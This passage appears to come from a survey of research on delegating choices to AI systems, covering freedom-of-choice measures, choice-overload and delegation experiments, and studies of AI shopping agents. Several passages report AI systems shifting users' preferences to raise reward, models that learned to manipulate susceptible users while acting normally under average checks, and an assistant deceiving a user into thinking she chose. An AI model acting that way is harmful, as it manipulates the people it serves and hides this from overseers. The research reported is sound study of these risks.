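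Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) wanted to measure freedom of choice separately from the value of what people choose. They proposed three axioms. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves a choice. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone. And if someone adds the same new option to two sets, the sets keep their order. Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies all three axioms:

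value of a set = number of options in it

The proof starts with the smallest sets, where the farmhouse alone and the hut alone offer equal freedom. Adding the harbour hotel to each shows that the farmhouse and hotel offer the same freedom as the hut and hotel, and similar steps show that any two sets of the same size are equal. Under the second axiom, two options offer more freedom than one, and adding the same options to both sides extends this to larger sets. Measured by the number of options, the traveller's freedom falls from 3 to 1 if only the farmhouse remains.

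Few people accept that freedom depends only on the number of options, so this conclusion is a useful test of the axioms. Amartya Sen objected that, under this rule, three dreadful options would offer as much freedom as three excellent ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves questioned the axiom that adding the same option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged. Someone who can travel only by train has no choice, and neither does someone who can travel only by blue car. But adding a red car seems to give the train passenger more freedom than it gives the driver of the blue car. Counting also implies that cutting a million holidays to a shortlist of three removes 99.9997% of the freedom, even though nobody could have compared them all.

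David Kreps (1979) valued flexibility instead. A person who doesn't know what she will want has a reason to keep several options open, and he measured this by the best option under each possible future taste:

value of a set = sum over future tastes of (probability of that taste × value of the best option under it)

Kreps showed that a person ranks sets of options as though she were using a sum of this kind if her rankings meet two conditions. A larger set is never worse than a smaller one within it, and an addition that is useless to a set stays useless after the set grows. The full set is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.5 to the traveller. The farmhouse alone is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, so she loses 2 if the assistant makes a binding booking there now. Removing only the harbour hotel would leave the value at 8.5, because that hotel isn't her best option in either mood.

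Kreps's measure suits AI delegates better than counting options does. It explains why a refundable booking is worth more than a non-refundable one, and why one distinctive option can matter more than thousands of similar ones. It also implies that if an assistant waits until the time of the trip and correctly predicts what the user then wants, she loses nothing by letting it choose. The measure leaves out any value she places on choosing in itself.

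Another problem is that the measure takes the probabilities of her future tastes as given. If the assistant could make sure that she wants the sea, the farmhouse alone would be worth 9, more than the full set was before, so narrowing what she can want would count as an improvement.

### Rewards for changing someone's preferences

Researchers who study this problem often model it as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the system observes a state, acts and receives a reward, and its action affects the next state. The state here includes the person's preferences:

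next preferences = f(present preferences, what the system shows)

A system that maximises its total reward over time takes this effect into account, like any other consequence of its actions, even if nobody programmed it to influence people.

Suppose a video service gets a reward equal to a viewer's enjoyment rating for each of two months. At first she would rate a month of long films 6 and a month of short videos 5. Watching films doesn't change her tastes, but after a month of short videos she would rate another month of them 9 and a month of films 3. Showing films in both months earns 6 + 6 = 12, and showing short videos in both earns 5 + 9 = 14. Showing films first and then short videos earns 11, and the reverse order earns 8. A service that looks only one month ahead therefore starts with films, while one that plans for both months starts with short videos.

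The service has gained 2 by changing her tastes, but whether she has gained is harder to settle. By her original tastes, the short videos were worth 5 + 5 = 10, so she has lost 2. By her new tastes, they were worth 18 and the films would have been worth 6. Planning only one step ahead isn't a complete safeguard, because if she had initially rated short videos 6.1, the short-sighted service would still have shown them and changed her tastes.

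In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed using records of past interactions to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would change its users' preferences. In their simulations, penalising a recommender for shifts outside a range that designers considered safe made it less manipulative, and it still kept users engaged. Because the users were simulated too, the study showed that the method can work when its model of how tastes change is roughly right, but did not test whether real tastes change that way.

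El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached a related result with a much simpler simulation. In it, recommendations affect a user's preferences, and optimizing the measure too hard becomes harmful. They argue that this exposes a flaw in testing algorithms on fixed datasets, because a dataset collected before launch contains the preferences people had before the algorithm influenced them.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues asked which preferences a system should serve if it can change them. They compared eight possible standards, including a person's initial preferences, final preferences and preferences at each moment. Each standard either allowed influence that people may not want or was so cautious that the system could hardly help them. Carroll and colleagues concluded that there may be no simple solution. Pettigrew's weights left the same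 problem open, but here the system also has an incentive to produce whichever future self is easiest to please.

Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues extended this work to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only about 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them. The models behaved normally with everyone else, so a check of average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

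### Markets in which agents do the buying

If many people delegate their purchases to AI systems, this affects whole markets. Economists often judge markets by the first welfare theorem, which guarantees, under certain assumptions, that a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The usual version assumes that people choose for themselves and that their preferences come from outside the market. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for markets in which AI systems can choose for people or change what they want.

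In Perrier's model, a person's welfare depends on what she consumes, her rights and the institutions around her. A delegate's objective may differ from her welfare. The theorem requires seven assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the traveller |
|---|---|
| People settle in advance whose welfare counts | Nobody has decided whether some AI systems have a welfare of their own |
| Every right that affects welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection | She values being able to cancel, but no rule or price covers it |
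| The delegate serves her welfare, or some cost or liability corrects the difference | The assistant favours hotels that pay it a fee |
| Nobody can manipulate her beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing regulation | A platform gives her a taste for the resorts it owns |
| Buyers can verify quality, origin and liability | Fake and genuine reviews look alike |
| Nobody can influence prices, and everyone does the best they can within their budget | One company's agents make so many bookings that they move prices |
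| Welfare changes smoothly, and a small change in something she can buy could always benefit her | She already has everything she wants |

Perrier shows that if all the assumptions hold, the classical proof still works with rights counted as goods alongside ordinary ones. Any outcome that is better for everyone would cost more than the economy can afford at current prices. If an assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, though the market may still be efficient. The theorem does not cover fairness, and it compares outcomes only under the same institutions.

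Perrier also derives a limit on how much a person can lose by delegating a choice. Suppose an assistant never misjudges the value of a holiday by more than €50. At worst it overrates its pick by €50 and underrates the best holiday by €50, so the traveller loses at most €100. The limit applies only if the assistant's objective and the traveller's welfare are measured on the same scale. It also becomes less useful as the option set grows, because the largest error grows too. Among a million holidays with normal errors, the largest error is about 5 standard deviations, so the limit is about 10, while the average loss is only 4.86 − 3.44 = 1.42.

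Perrier accepts that conflicted agents, manipulation and hidden quality are familiar market failures, but argues that AI makes them more common and larger in scale. The paper doesn't try to measure this effect. The theorem requires the delegate's choices to be among those that are best for the person, which assumes away much of what worries people about delegation. It is therefore more useful as a list of conditions that must hold than as reassurance about actual markets. Like Ruan, Perrier values satisfying an induced preference differently from satisfying one a person formed herself, but the theorem doesn't depend on that view.

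### Income that doesn't reveal welfare

Economists often infer what is good for people from what they choose. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, examine this inference when an AI agent decides how much a person works. For example, a platform's agent might choose a courier's shifts, and the tax authority sees what she earns but not how the agent chose.

A courier who sets her own hours stops when another hour's pay is no longer worth the effort. Her last hour was barely worth working, so working slightly less would make almost no difference to her welfare. Economists rely on this when they calculate the effects of a tax. If a higher tax leads her to work an hour less, they can ignore the direct effect of that hour on her welfare and count only the tax she pays and the change in government revenue.

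The calculation fails if an agent chose the hours for its own reasons. Suppose two couriers each value the last hour's pay at 10. One has an agent that overworks her, and she values avoiding that hour's effort at 14. The other has an agent that gives her too few shifts, and she values avoiding it at 7. If a tax increase leads both agents to cut an hour, the overworked courier gains 4 and the underworked one loses 3. Zhang and colleagues prove that two economies can have the same incomes and the same responses to a tax while the effects on welfare differ in this way. They call such income welfare-opaque.

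They therefore add a term to the standard formula for the best tax rate, to measure how far agents push people above or below the hours that would suit them. A higher tax on extra earnings does additional good where agents get people to work too much, and additional harm where agents get them to work too little. With this term, an economist can again calculate the effect of a small tax change, and upper and lower limits on the term give limits on the effect. The result assumes that people's true preferences stay fixed and that platforms don't change how they steer workers when the tax changes. If platforms respond, they could reduce or increase the benefit to workers, and the theory doesn't determine which.

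To test whether agents differ in this way, the authors ran 4,500 tests with five language models. Each model chose weekly hours from a table that showed a welfare score for every option. When told only to maximise the score as a personal assistant, the models did so in all 450 runs. The authors then added a platform's interest in getting more work done and ran each model 720 times. Claude still chose the best-scoring hours in 711 runs. GPT-mini chose longer hours in 196 runs and shorter ones in 11, while GLM chose longer hours in 20 and shorter ones in 65. Qwen departed from the best-scoring hours in 224 runs, but its average change was only 0.15 hours because it erred in both directions.

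The researchers invented the welfare score, and no real person worked the hours. The tests do show that the same conflict of interest can push different models in opposite directions, so an economist couldn't correct for it by assuming that all agents overwork people. The models also depended on being shown the scores. In a follow-up, they found the best option in all 89 valid answers when they saw the scores, in only 26 of 90 when they had to calculate the scores from the formula, and in 3 of 89 when they had only the underlying facts about pay and fatigue.

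Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting the missing information by asking workers how many hours they want and recording what agents recommend and when people overrule them. Each kind of evidence would narrow the range of possible effects on welfare. The same difficulty would arise with spending, since a record of holidays an assistant booked doesn't show whether the traveller would have chosen them.

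## Experiments on people who choose, delegate or are chosen for

A record of bookings can't show whether a traveller would have picked the same holidays herself, but an experiment can come closer. Researchers let some participants choose for themselves and make the choice for others, then compare the two groups' satisfaction, performance and sense of freedom. Most of these experiments are short, and many involve minor choices, such as jams or a hypothetical taxi ride.

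### Six jams or twenty-four

Choice overload occurs when having more options leads people to make worse decisions, feel less satisfied or not decide at all. The best-known demonstration comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). On two Saturdays they ran a tasting table in a Californian grocery store, with 24 jams at some hours and 6 at others, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for a dollar off. When the table had 24 jams, 145 of 242 passing shoppers stopped (60%), compared with 104 of 260 (40%) when it had 6. But only 4 of those 145 then bought a jam (3%), compared with 31 of the 104 (30%).

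Iyengar and Lepper also ran an experiment with chocolates on 134 students. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 6.3 among students who picked one chocolate from 6, 5.5 among those who picked one from 30, and 4.9 among those who got one that the researchers had assigned without regard to their taste. An assistant that knew the students' tastes might have chosen better for them than the researchers did.

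Later experiments often failed to find overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger set of options was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But results varied more between studies than chance would explain, which suggests that overload depends on the circumstances.

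Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 comparisons covering 7,202 people and found four circumstances that make choice overload more likely: the options are hard to compare, the task itself is difficult (because time is short, for example), people don't know what they want, or they mean to pick something rather than browse.

The two meta-analyses are compatible. Suppose a long menu makes undecided diners worse off by 0.4 standard deviations and diners who know what they like better off by the same amount. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero, even though the menu affects everyone. The effects of the four conditions are less certain than if one large experiment had varied all of them, because the studies also differed in many other ways.

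This evidence suggests that a choice of a million holidays would hardly trouble a traveller who wants her usual guesthouse, but might well overwhelm one who has typed "quiet" and isn't sure what she means by it. A shortlist of three should help the second traveller, but the experiments don't show which holidays should be on it. Iyengar and Lepper's small display held jams from the same range as the large one, whereas an assistant picks the three holidays using an estimate of her preferences that may be wrong.

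### What people give up to keep a decision

People may keep a decision because they expect to choose better than anyone else would, so keeping it doesn't show that they value deciding for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated these motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants could make a decision about a joint project themselves or delegate it to a partner, and they stated the minimum they would require of the partner in order to delegate. Each answer defined two gambles, one from keeping the decision and one from delegating it at that minimum. Someone who cared only about money should have found both equally attractive.

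The researchers later offered participants the same gambles with no decision attached and asked what guaranteed sum each was worth to them. On average, participants valued the gamble from delegating about 17% more than the one from keeping the decision. They had therefore wanted compensation for giving up the decision itself, as if a person would give up a choice worth €100 to her only for about €117.

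Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured something similar, which they called the control premium. Participants could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and they also estimated each person's chance of getting it right. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had wanted only to earn the most money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings to keep control.

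A premium of this size could justify the traveller choosing for herself when her pick is nearly as good as the assistant's, but not when the assistant's is much better, unless she values choosing her holidays far more than these participants valued answering a quiz question.

People will pay for control, but their wish to decide doesn't seem to rest mainly on an illusion that choosing improves their chances. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to win. In older studies, people who had picked their own lottery ticket were reluctant to sell or exchange it, and many psychologists concluded that choosing makes people feel luckier. Klusowski and colleagues point out that the tickets often showed football players, letters or symbols, so people may have picked one they liked. They may also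 have dreaded seeing a ticket win after giving it away.

Grüner and Rohde suggest in *The Value of Choice* that the premium people place on choosing might lead someone to reject a recommendation just to have made a choice, even if she likes the alternatives less. How much people care about choosing also depends on who would choose instead. In a 1999 study of about 100 American schoolchildren, Iyengar and Lepper found that white children worked longest on puzzles they had picked themselves, while Asian American children worked longest on puzzles they believed their mothers had picked. People are unlikely to feel as loyal to a company's software as they do to their mothers.

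### When choosing makes people less satisfied

People can want to choose and then enjoy the result less because they did. In *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing* (2004), Simona Botti and Iyengar compared people who chose an option with people who were given one. When the options were appealing, such as yogurt with cocoa or mint, the choosers were more satisfied. When the options were unappealing, such as yogurt with sage or chili powder, the choosers were less satisfied, perhaps because they had only themselves to blame. People still said they would rather choose, even when the options were unappealing.

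Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed parents whose babies had died in intensive care after doctors withdrew life support. In France the doctors had made the decision, while in the United States the parents had. André, Carmon and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the French parents were less distressed and coped better with their grief, while the American parents felt more guilt and often doubted their decision. Most of the French parents were grateful to the doctors, but some wished they had been more involved. The parents weren't randomly assigned to a country, and French and American families differ in many other ways that could affect grief. Still, the study gives a reason besides saving time to want someone else to make a decision.

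Demirdag, Shu and Chen compared choosing with letting an algorithm choose, in four studies of everyday services. In the largest, 2,000 people imagined getting a reusable water bottle from a vending machine. Average excitement was 3.65 among those who chose the bottle and 3.86 among those who had it chosen for them, a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. In another study, 419 students imagined renting an electric scooter. They were more satisfied when the service picked the scooter, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not the scooters were identical.

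A further 644 people imagined an Uber ride. Those who couldn't choose the driver tipped more than those who could, although people in an earlier survey didn't mind whether they had the choice. Information about the driver made people willing to pay more, but only if they were choosing. In the last study, with 640 people, choosing reduced enjoyment when participants were accountable to nobody but increased it when they were accountable to a friend. So a traveller might enjoy a week alone more if the assistant booked it, and a week with friends more if she had picked it for them. These findings are suggestive at best, because nobody received a bottle or took a ride, the effects were small, and several only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

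André and colleagues also cite work by Botti and Ann McGill (2011) in which people were more satisfied with products meant for pleasure when they had chosen them themselves than when an expert had. The effect of choosing may therefore depend on whether something is for pleasure, like a holiday, or for practical use, like a kettle.

Having some say over their lives may matter most to people who have very little. In 1976, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of an American nursing home. On one floor, a manager told residents that they were responsible for their own lives and gave each a plant to look after. On the other, he told residents that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. After three weeks, interviews and nurses' ratings suggested that 93% of the residents on the first floor had improved overall, compared with 21% on the other.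 Because the study compared only two floors, other differences between them, such as the nurses, could have caused some of the gap.

### Choosing something and coming to like it

A person might also be happier with what she chose because choosing it changed her taste. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had 225 women rate household products such as toasters, choose one of two to take home, and then rate them all again. They rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this method the free-choice paradigm, and for half a century they took such results as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

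Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that the method can't distinguish a change in preferences from a better measurement of them. Suppose a woman would accurately rate Crete 7 and Sicily 6, but she is still getting used to the scale and rates both 6.5. She chooses Crete because she likes it more. When she rates them again, she does so accurately, and the gap between her ratings grows from 0 to 1 even though choosing didn't change her tastes.

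To show that this could happen in practice, Chen and Risen (2010) asked some participants to rate things twice before choosing. The second ratings still moved in favour of what those people later chose, and the choice can't have caused that change because it hadn't happened yet. The classic experiments had therefore overstated the effect of choosing on preferences by some unknown amount, though choosing may still change them.

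In Sharot (2010), people rated holiday destinations, then chose between two without seeing which they were, so that their existing tastes couldn't guide the choice. After learning which one they had picked, they rated it more highly than before. In a comparison condition, a computer chose for them, and their ratings didn't change.

In Johansson (2013), *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected as though they had picked it. When they chose again, they picked those rejected faces more often than before, and at the end of the experiment they also rated them as more attractive. They had originally preferred the other faces, so more accurate measurement of their existing tastes can't explain the change.

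Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that avoid Chen and Risen's problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. *Don't Always Prefer My Chosen Objects* reports that the effect is weaker in people with a low sense of autonomy.

If these results carry over, the traveller will like the farmhouse slightly more if she picked it than if a delegate did, even if it suits her equally well. Whether that is a drawback of delegating depends on the theory of well-being. Hedonists count the extra enjoyment as a benefit. But it would also make satisfaction ratings a poor way to compare the traveller's judgement of holidays with the assistant's, because she would rate her own picks higher even if they were no better. Johansson's trick also suggests that an assistant could dishonestly produce the same effect by letting her believe that she made the choice.

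The effect is less clear for the agents now on sale, which choose one item and wait for approval. Approving a purchase might feel enough like choosing to make people like the item as much as if they had chosen it themselves, or it might feel like the computer's decision in Sharot's comparison condition.

### Working with an AI that narrows or takes over

In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), Faas, Bergs and colleagues tested what happens when an AI system removes options. They recruited 274 people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or strong wind, and had to pick the right action from a list of six. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, the AI greyed out all but four, two or one. It never greyed out the right action, so people with only one action left could not choose a wrong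 one.

People with a single action were inevitably more accurate than people with two or more, but they also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful. Both effects grew over the ten videos. Among people with more than one action, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Feeling free may help people do well, or people who found the task easy may have felt more in control of it.

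The study measured felt autonomy, which isn't the same as having an adequate range of options. People left with two of the six actions still felt that they were choosing. A traveller with a shortlist of two might likewise feel quite free. Her feelings are good evidence about her motivation, but they don't reliably show how much the system has decided for her.

Some workers try to take back control. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main job had become entering data into an AI system and passing on its decision. The officers started manipulating the data to influence the result.

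In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) kept the AI's ability the same and varied how much people delegated to it. In groups of three, 243 participants played a bargaining game with coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the game picked one of them at random to make the trade. After nine turns, players kept any gain over their chips' starting value.

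Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that traded better than people did. As an adviser, the AI suggested a move before the player made one. As a coach, it criticised the move the player proposed. As a delegate, it made the move for the player. Players could ignore the AI on any turn and make their own move.

Although 44% of participants liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate, groups gained significantly more than they did without AI only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint gains than people's in all three games, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to trading as people normally did. The delegate did better because nobody edited its proposals. It also helped the players who weren't using it rather than exploiting them,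 and their gains rose by 21.6% because they had better offers to accept.

The evidence is weaker for the people who delegated. The main comparison covers everyone who was offered the delegate, including those who never used it. Adjusting for this makes the estimated gain for individuals about 1.5 times as large, but Zhu and colleagues call this estimate only suggestive.

In this game, overriding the AI was usually a mistake, because the researchers had told everyone, including the AI, exactly what each chip was worth to the player. Outside the game, a traveller who overrules her AI assistant may know something it doesn't. The experiment therefore shows how much people lose by interfering when the AI's estimate of their preferences is right, but not how often they would be right to interfere when the estimate is wrong.

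It also matters whose interests the AI serves. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, first measured people's preferences and then had them choose with the help of personalised algorithms. When the algorithms were based only on the user's own benefit, people chose options with a higher expected value. In an experiment described in ProMarket, 265 participants each had €15 to buy and keep an item of clothing from Amazon. Those who relied on ChatGPT for advice spent more but didn't get better products. This happened without anyone deliberately biasing the advice, since a single confident recommendation may be enough to make people look less at the price.

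### Choosing against a prediction

An assistant is useful mainly when it estimates preferences accurately, but people may not like being predictable. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) describes a study of people booking travel. After participants heard that their choices could be predicted, they deliberately chose trips that didn't match their stated preferences.

Rom Schrift and colleagues ran a similar experiment, which André and colleagues summarise. Participants who believed that a computer program could use preferences the researchers had measured to predict their choices tended to choose options they liked less. Others, who believed that the program could tell how consistent their choices were with those preferences, stuck with their favourites. Predictability made no difference when people ranked the options instead of choosing one.

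People who ranked the options still knew what they liked, so the prediction hadn't confused them or changed their tastes. Those who heard about consistency didn't rebel, so they didn't object to a computer analysing them. The most natural explanation for the behaviour is that people wanted to show, at the moment of choosing, that the choice was still up to them. Neither summary gives the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it is unclear how common this is.

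If the traveller rejects the farmhouse for this reason, she gets a worse week by her own standards. On a desire-satisfaction theory, rejecting it could still be better for her if she wants to be unpredictable strongly enough. But the assistant's estimate of her taste will become less accurate, because it will treat her choice of a noisy hotel as evidence of what she likes. Most assistants recommend a hotel without telling the user that they predicted her choice, and people who use them every day may stop minding being predicted, so a one-off experiment can't show whether the defiance lasts.

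### What practice with AI does to skill

Mill's argument that judgement develops through use implies that people who stop choosing will get worse at it. In the best-known experiment on AI and lost practice, Bastani and colleagues (2025, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*) studied nearly a thousand pupils learning mathematics at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some had only their notes and textbooks, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers and avoided giving away the answer.

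The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. Compared with pupils who had never had AI, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in the exam, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot, many of whom had just asked it for the answer, didn't report having learned less.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found similar evidence in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, they had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. Like the results from the tutor in the Turkish school, this suggests that people learn less because AI does the work for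 them, not simply because they have access to it.

These people were learning something new, while an adult traveller already knows how to compare hotels. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that established skills can also fade. They followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign the 1,443 patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

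All three studies concern tasks with a right answer that an outsider can check. Choosing a holiday or a career also takes such skills, like noticing hidden costs or doubting a glowing review, and the findings probably carry over to those fairly well. They are much weaker evidence about how people find out what they care about. A person learns that partly by living with her choices, and she may still learn it from staying in a farmhouse that an assistant booked, as long as she notices what she liked about it. She also still makes hundreds of other decisions a day, whereas a pupil who lets a chatbot do her algebra may get no other practice at it.

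In one respect, the danger could be greater outside school. The Turkish pupils didn't realise they had learned less, but the exam showed it within hours. No exam tests whether a person can still run her own life, and if her assistant is always available, she may never discover that she has lost the ability.

A direct test would randomly assign some people a delegate to choose their holidays, meals and purchases for a year, then take it away and measure how well they chose for themselves and how happy they were with the results. The longest of the AI experiments described here lasted only four classroom sessions.

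## Experiments on how AI delegates choose

The AI delegate in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game had exact information about what every chip was worth to the player, but a delegate that books a holiday has only an estimate of what the traveller wants. Researchers can test such an estimate by giving a person and an AI model the same options and counting how often they choose alike. They can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and check whether the model's choice changes.

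### Telling a delegate or showing it

A person can tell an AI delegate what she wants or let it infer this from her past choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches using lotteries. They had 267 American adults choose between the lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent's choices could determine participants' bonuses, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Participants then made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict those choices.

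| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her choices in two easy problems | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

Just two earlier choices worked as well as the written instructions if they came from the harder problems or from problems designed to reveal common departures from economic theory. Choices from easy problems helped less because nearly everyone answers those problems the same way.

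The gap between showing and telling is real but small, less than half a question out of 13. Even with all 13 choices, the model picked the lottery the person had not chosen about a quarter of the time. No delegate could match every choice, because people don't always choose the same way when given the same problem twice.

The instructions seem to have done worse because people left things out. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions of the same people averaged 1,546. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out.

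The agent based on past choices worked better for 46% of participants and the one based on instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When participants for whom one agent worked better had to choose between the two, 56% picked the better one, which isn't clearly above chance.

Past choices had an advantage in this experiment because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A traveller planning her first holiday with a baby has no record of similar trips, so the assistant might learn more from a sentence about cots and nap times than from ten years of bookings.

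### Popular picks and narrow ones

A delegate's misses may also lean in one direction. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested whether AI agents make people's choices more alike and less varied. They measured distinctiveness by how unpopular a person's typical pick was. In their Facebook data, for example, 12,353 people followed Eminem's page and 69 followed Edith Piaf's. They measured topical diversity by how evenly the picks were spread over categories:

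diversity = −(sum over categories of share × log₂ share) ÷ log₂(number of categories)

Twelve films spread evenly over six genres score 1, six dramas and six comedies score 0.39, and twelve dramas score 0. Another measure captured how much the picks differed in other ways, such as plot descriptions.

In the first study, GPT-4o acted for 1,000 American Facebook users, repeatedly choosing between two pages that the user already followed. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised agent had the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Compared with random picks from the same pairs, the generic agent's picks were less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised agent's by 0.08. Topical diversity fell by 0.21 with the generic agent and 0.31 with the personalised one. These effects are small, and because the comparison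 is with random picks, it doesn't show what users would have chosen themselves.

The second study compared people's choices directly with an AI agent's. From lists of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, 348 people chose 10 to 15 of each, and GPT-5-mini then chose the same number for them. The researchers varied whether the agent picked everything at once or one title at a time, and what it knew about the person. That information could include a summary drawn from the person's ChatGPT history or the titles they had just picked, which the agent couldn't pick again. The table gives the difference between the agent's choices and people's own in standard deviations.

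| What the agent knew | How it picked | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Diversity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Summary | All at once | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Past choices | All at once | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Past choices | One at a time | +0.49 | −1.58 | −1.04 |
| Both | All at once | +0.69 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Both | One at a time | +0.71 | −0.83 | −0.65 |

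The generic agent strongly favoured popular titles. When it was personalised with a summary, it picked more obscure titles than people chose for themselves. Variety fell most when the agent knew only past choices and picked one title at a time. Picking all the titles at once largely prevented this drop, and an agent that also had the summary chose about as varied a set as people did.

One cause may be that an agent picking one title at a time added each pick to the list of the person's past choices, so it soon treated its own guesses as evidence of their taste. This can't be the whole explanation, because the generic agent kept no such list and its topical diversity also fell, to 0.80 below people's, when it picked one title at a time. Repeatedly taking the most likely option is enough to narrow a collection. A holiday assistant would normally choose one trip at a time too, since people book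 one summer at a time.

An agent's picks can also match people's tastes on average without matching each person's. People with unusually obscure or varied tastes mostly didn't get more obscure or varied picks from their agents. The clearest exception was the agent that worked from past choices and picked everything at once. Measuring obscurity and variety doesn't show whether the agent found titles the person would have picked, because two people can have equally varied collections with no film in common.

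### What sways a delegate

An agent has to decide whatever its user doesn't specify. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined how 17 models did this in a simulated online shop. Each agent saw two similar products in separate browser tabs and had to put one in the cart. The researchers varied which product came first and sometimes added a persuasive line such as "This product is a best seller!" They also had 30 people each make 50 choices between the same products.

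The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being the one chosen.

| Feature of the product | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 4.0 | 16.7 | −9.2 | 88.8 |
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 2.9 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 | −0.9 |
| Persuasive line | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 0.5 |

Only the persuasive lines had a statistically significant effect on people's choices. Ratings and prices affected most models' choices far more than people's, and o4 Mini favoured the higher-rated product by 81 points. GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product was presented first.

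Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. That conclusion is too strong, because only 8 of the 17 models in this comparison reacted to the persuasive lines more than people did. It is also not a mistake to prefer a better-rated or cheaper product, or one with a "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer. Averaging also affects people and models differently. Thirty shoppers disagree with each other, so their preferences partly cancel out, while a model applies much the same rule every time. A single shopper who always buys the higher-rated product would look as extreme as o4 Mini.

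That uniformity is still a problem for anyone whose taste differs from the rule. Telling the agent about that taste helps, but the agent can overcorrect. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated the choice and other features lost most of their influence. A traveller who mentions money in passing could end up in the cheap room above the harbour bar.

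When the researchers gave both products the same price and rating, the models chose based on less relevant features. GPT-4o favoured the product with the persuasive line by 62 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the one presented second by 47. This matters little to a shopper if the two products really are equally good, but it might matter a great deal to the sellers.

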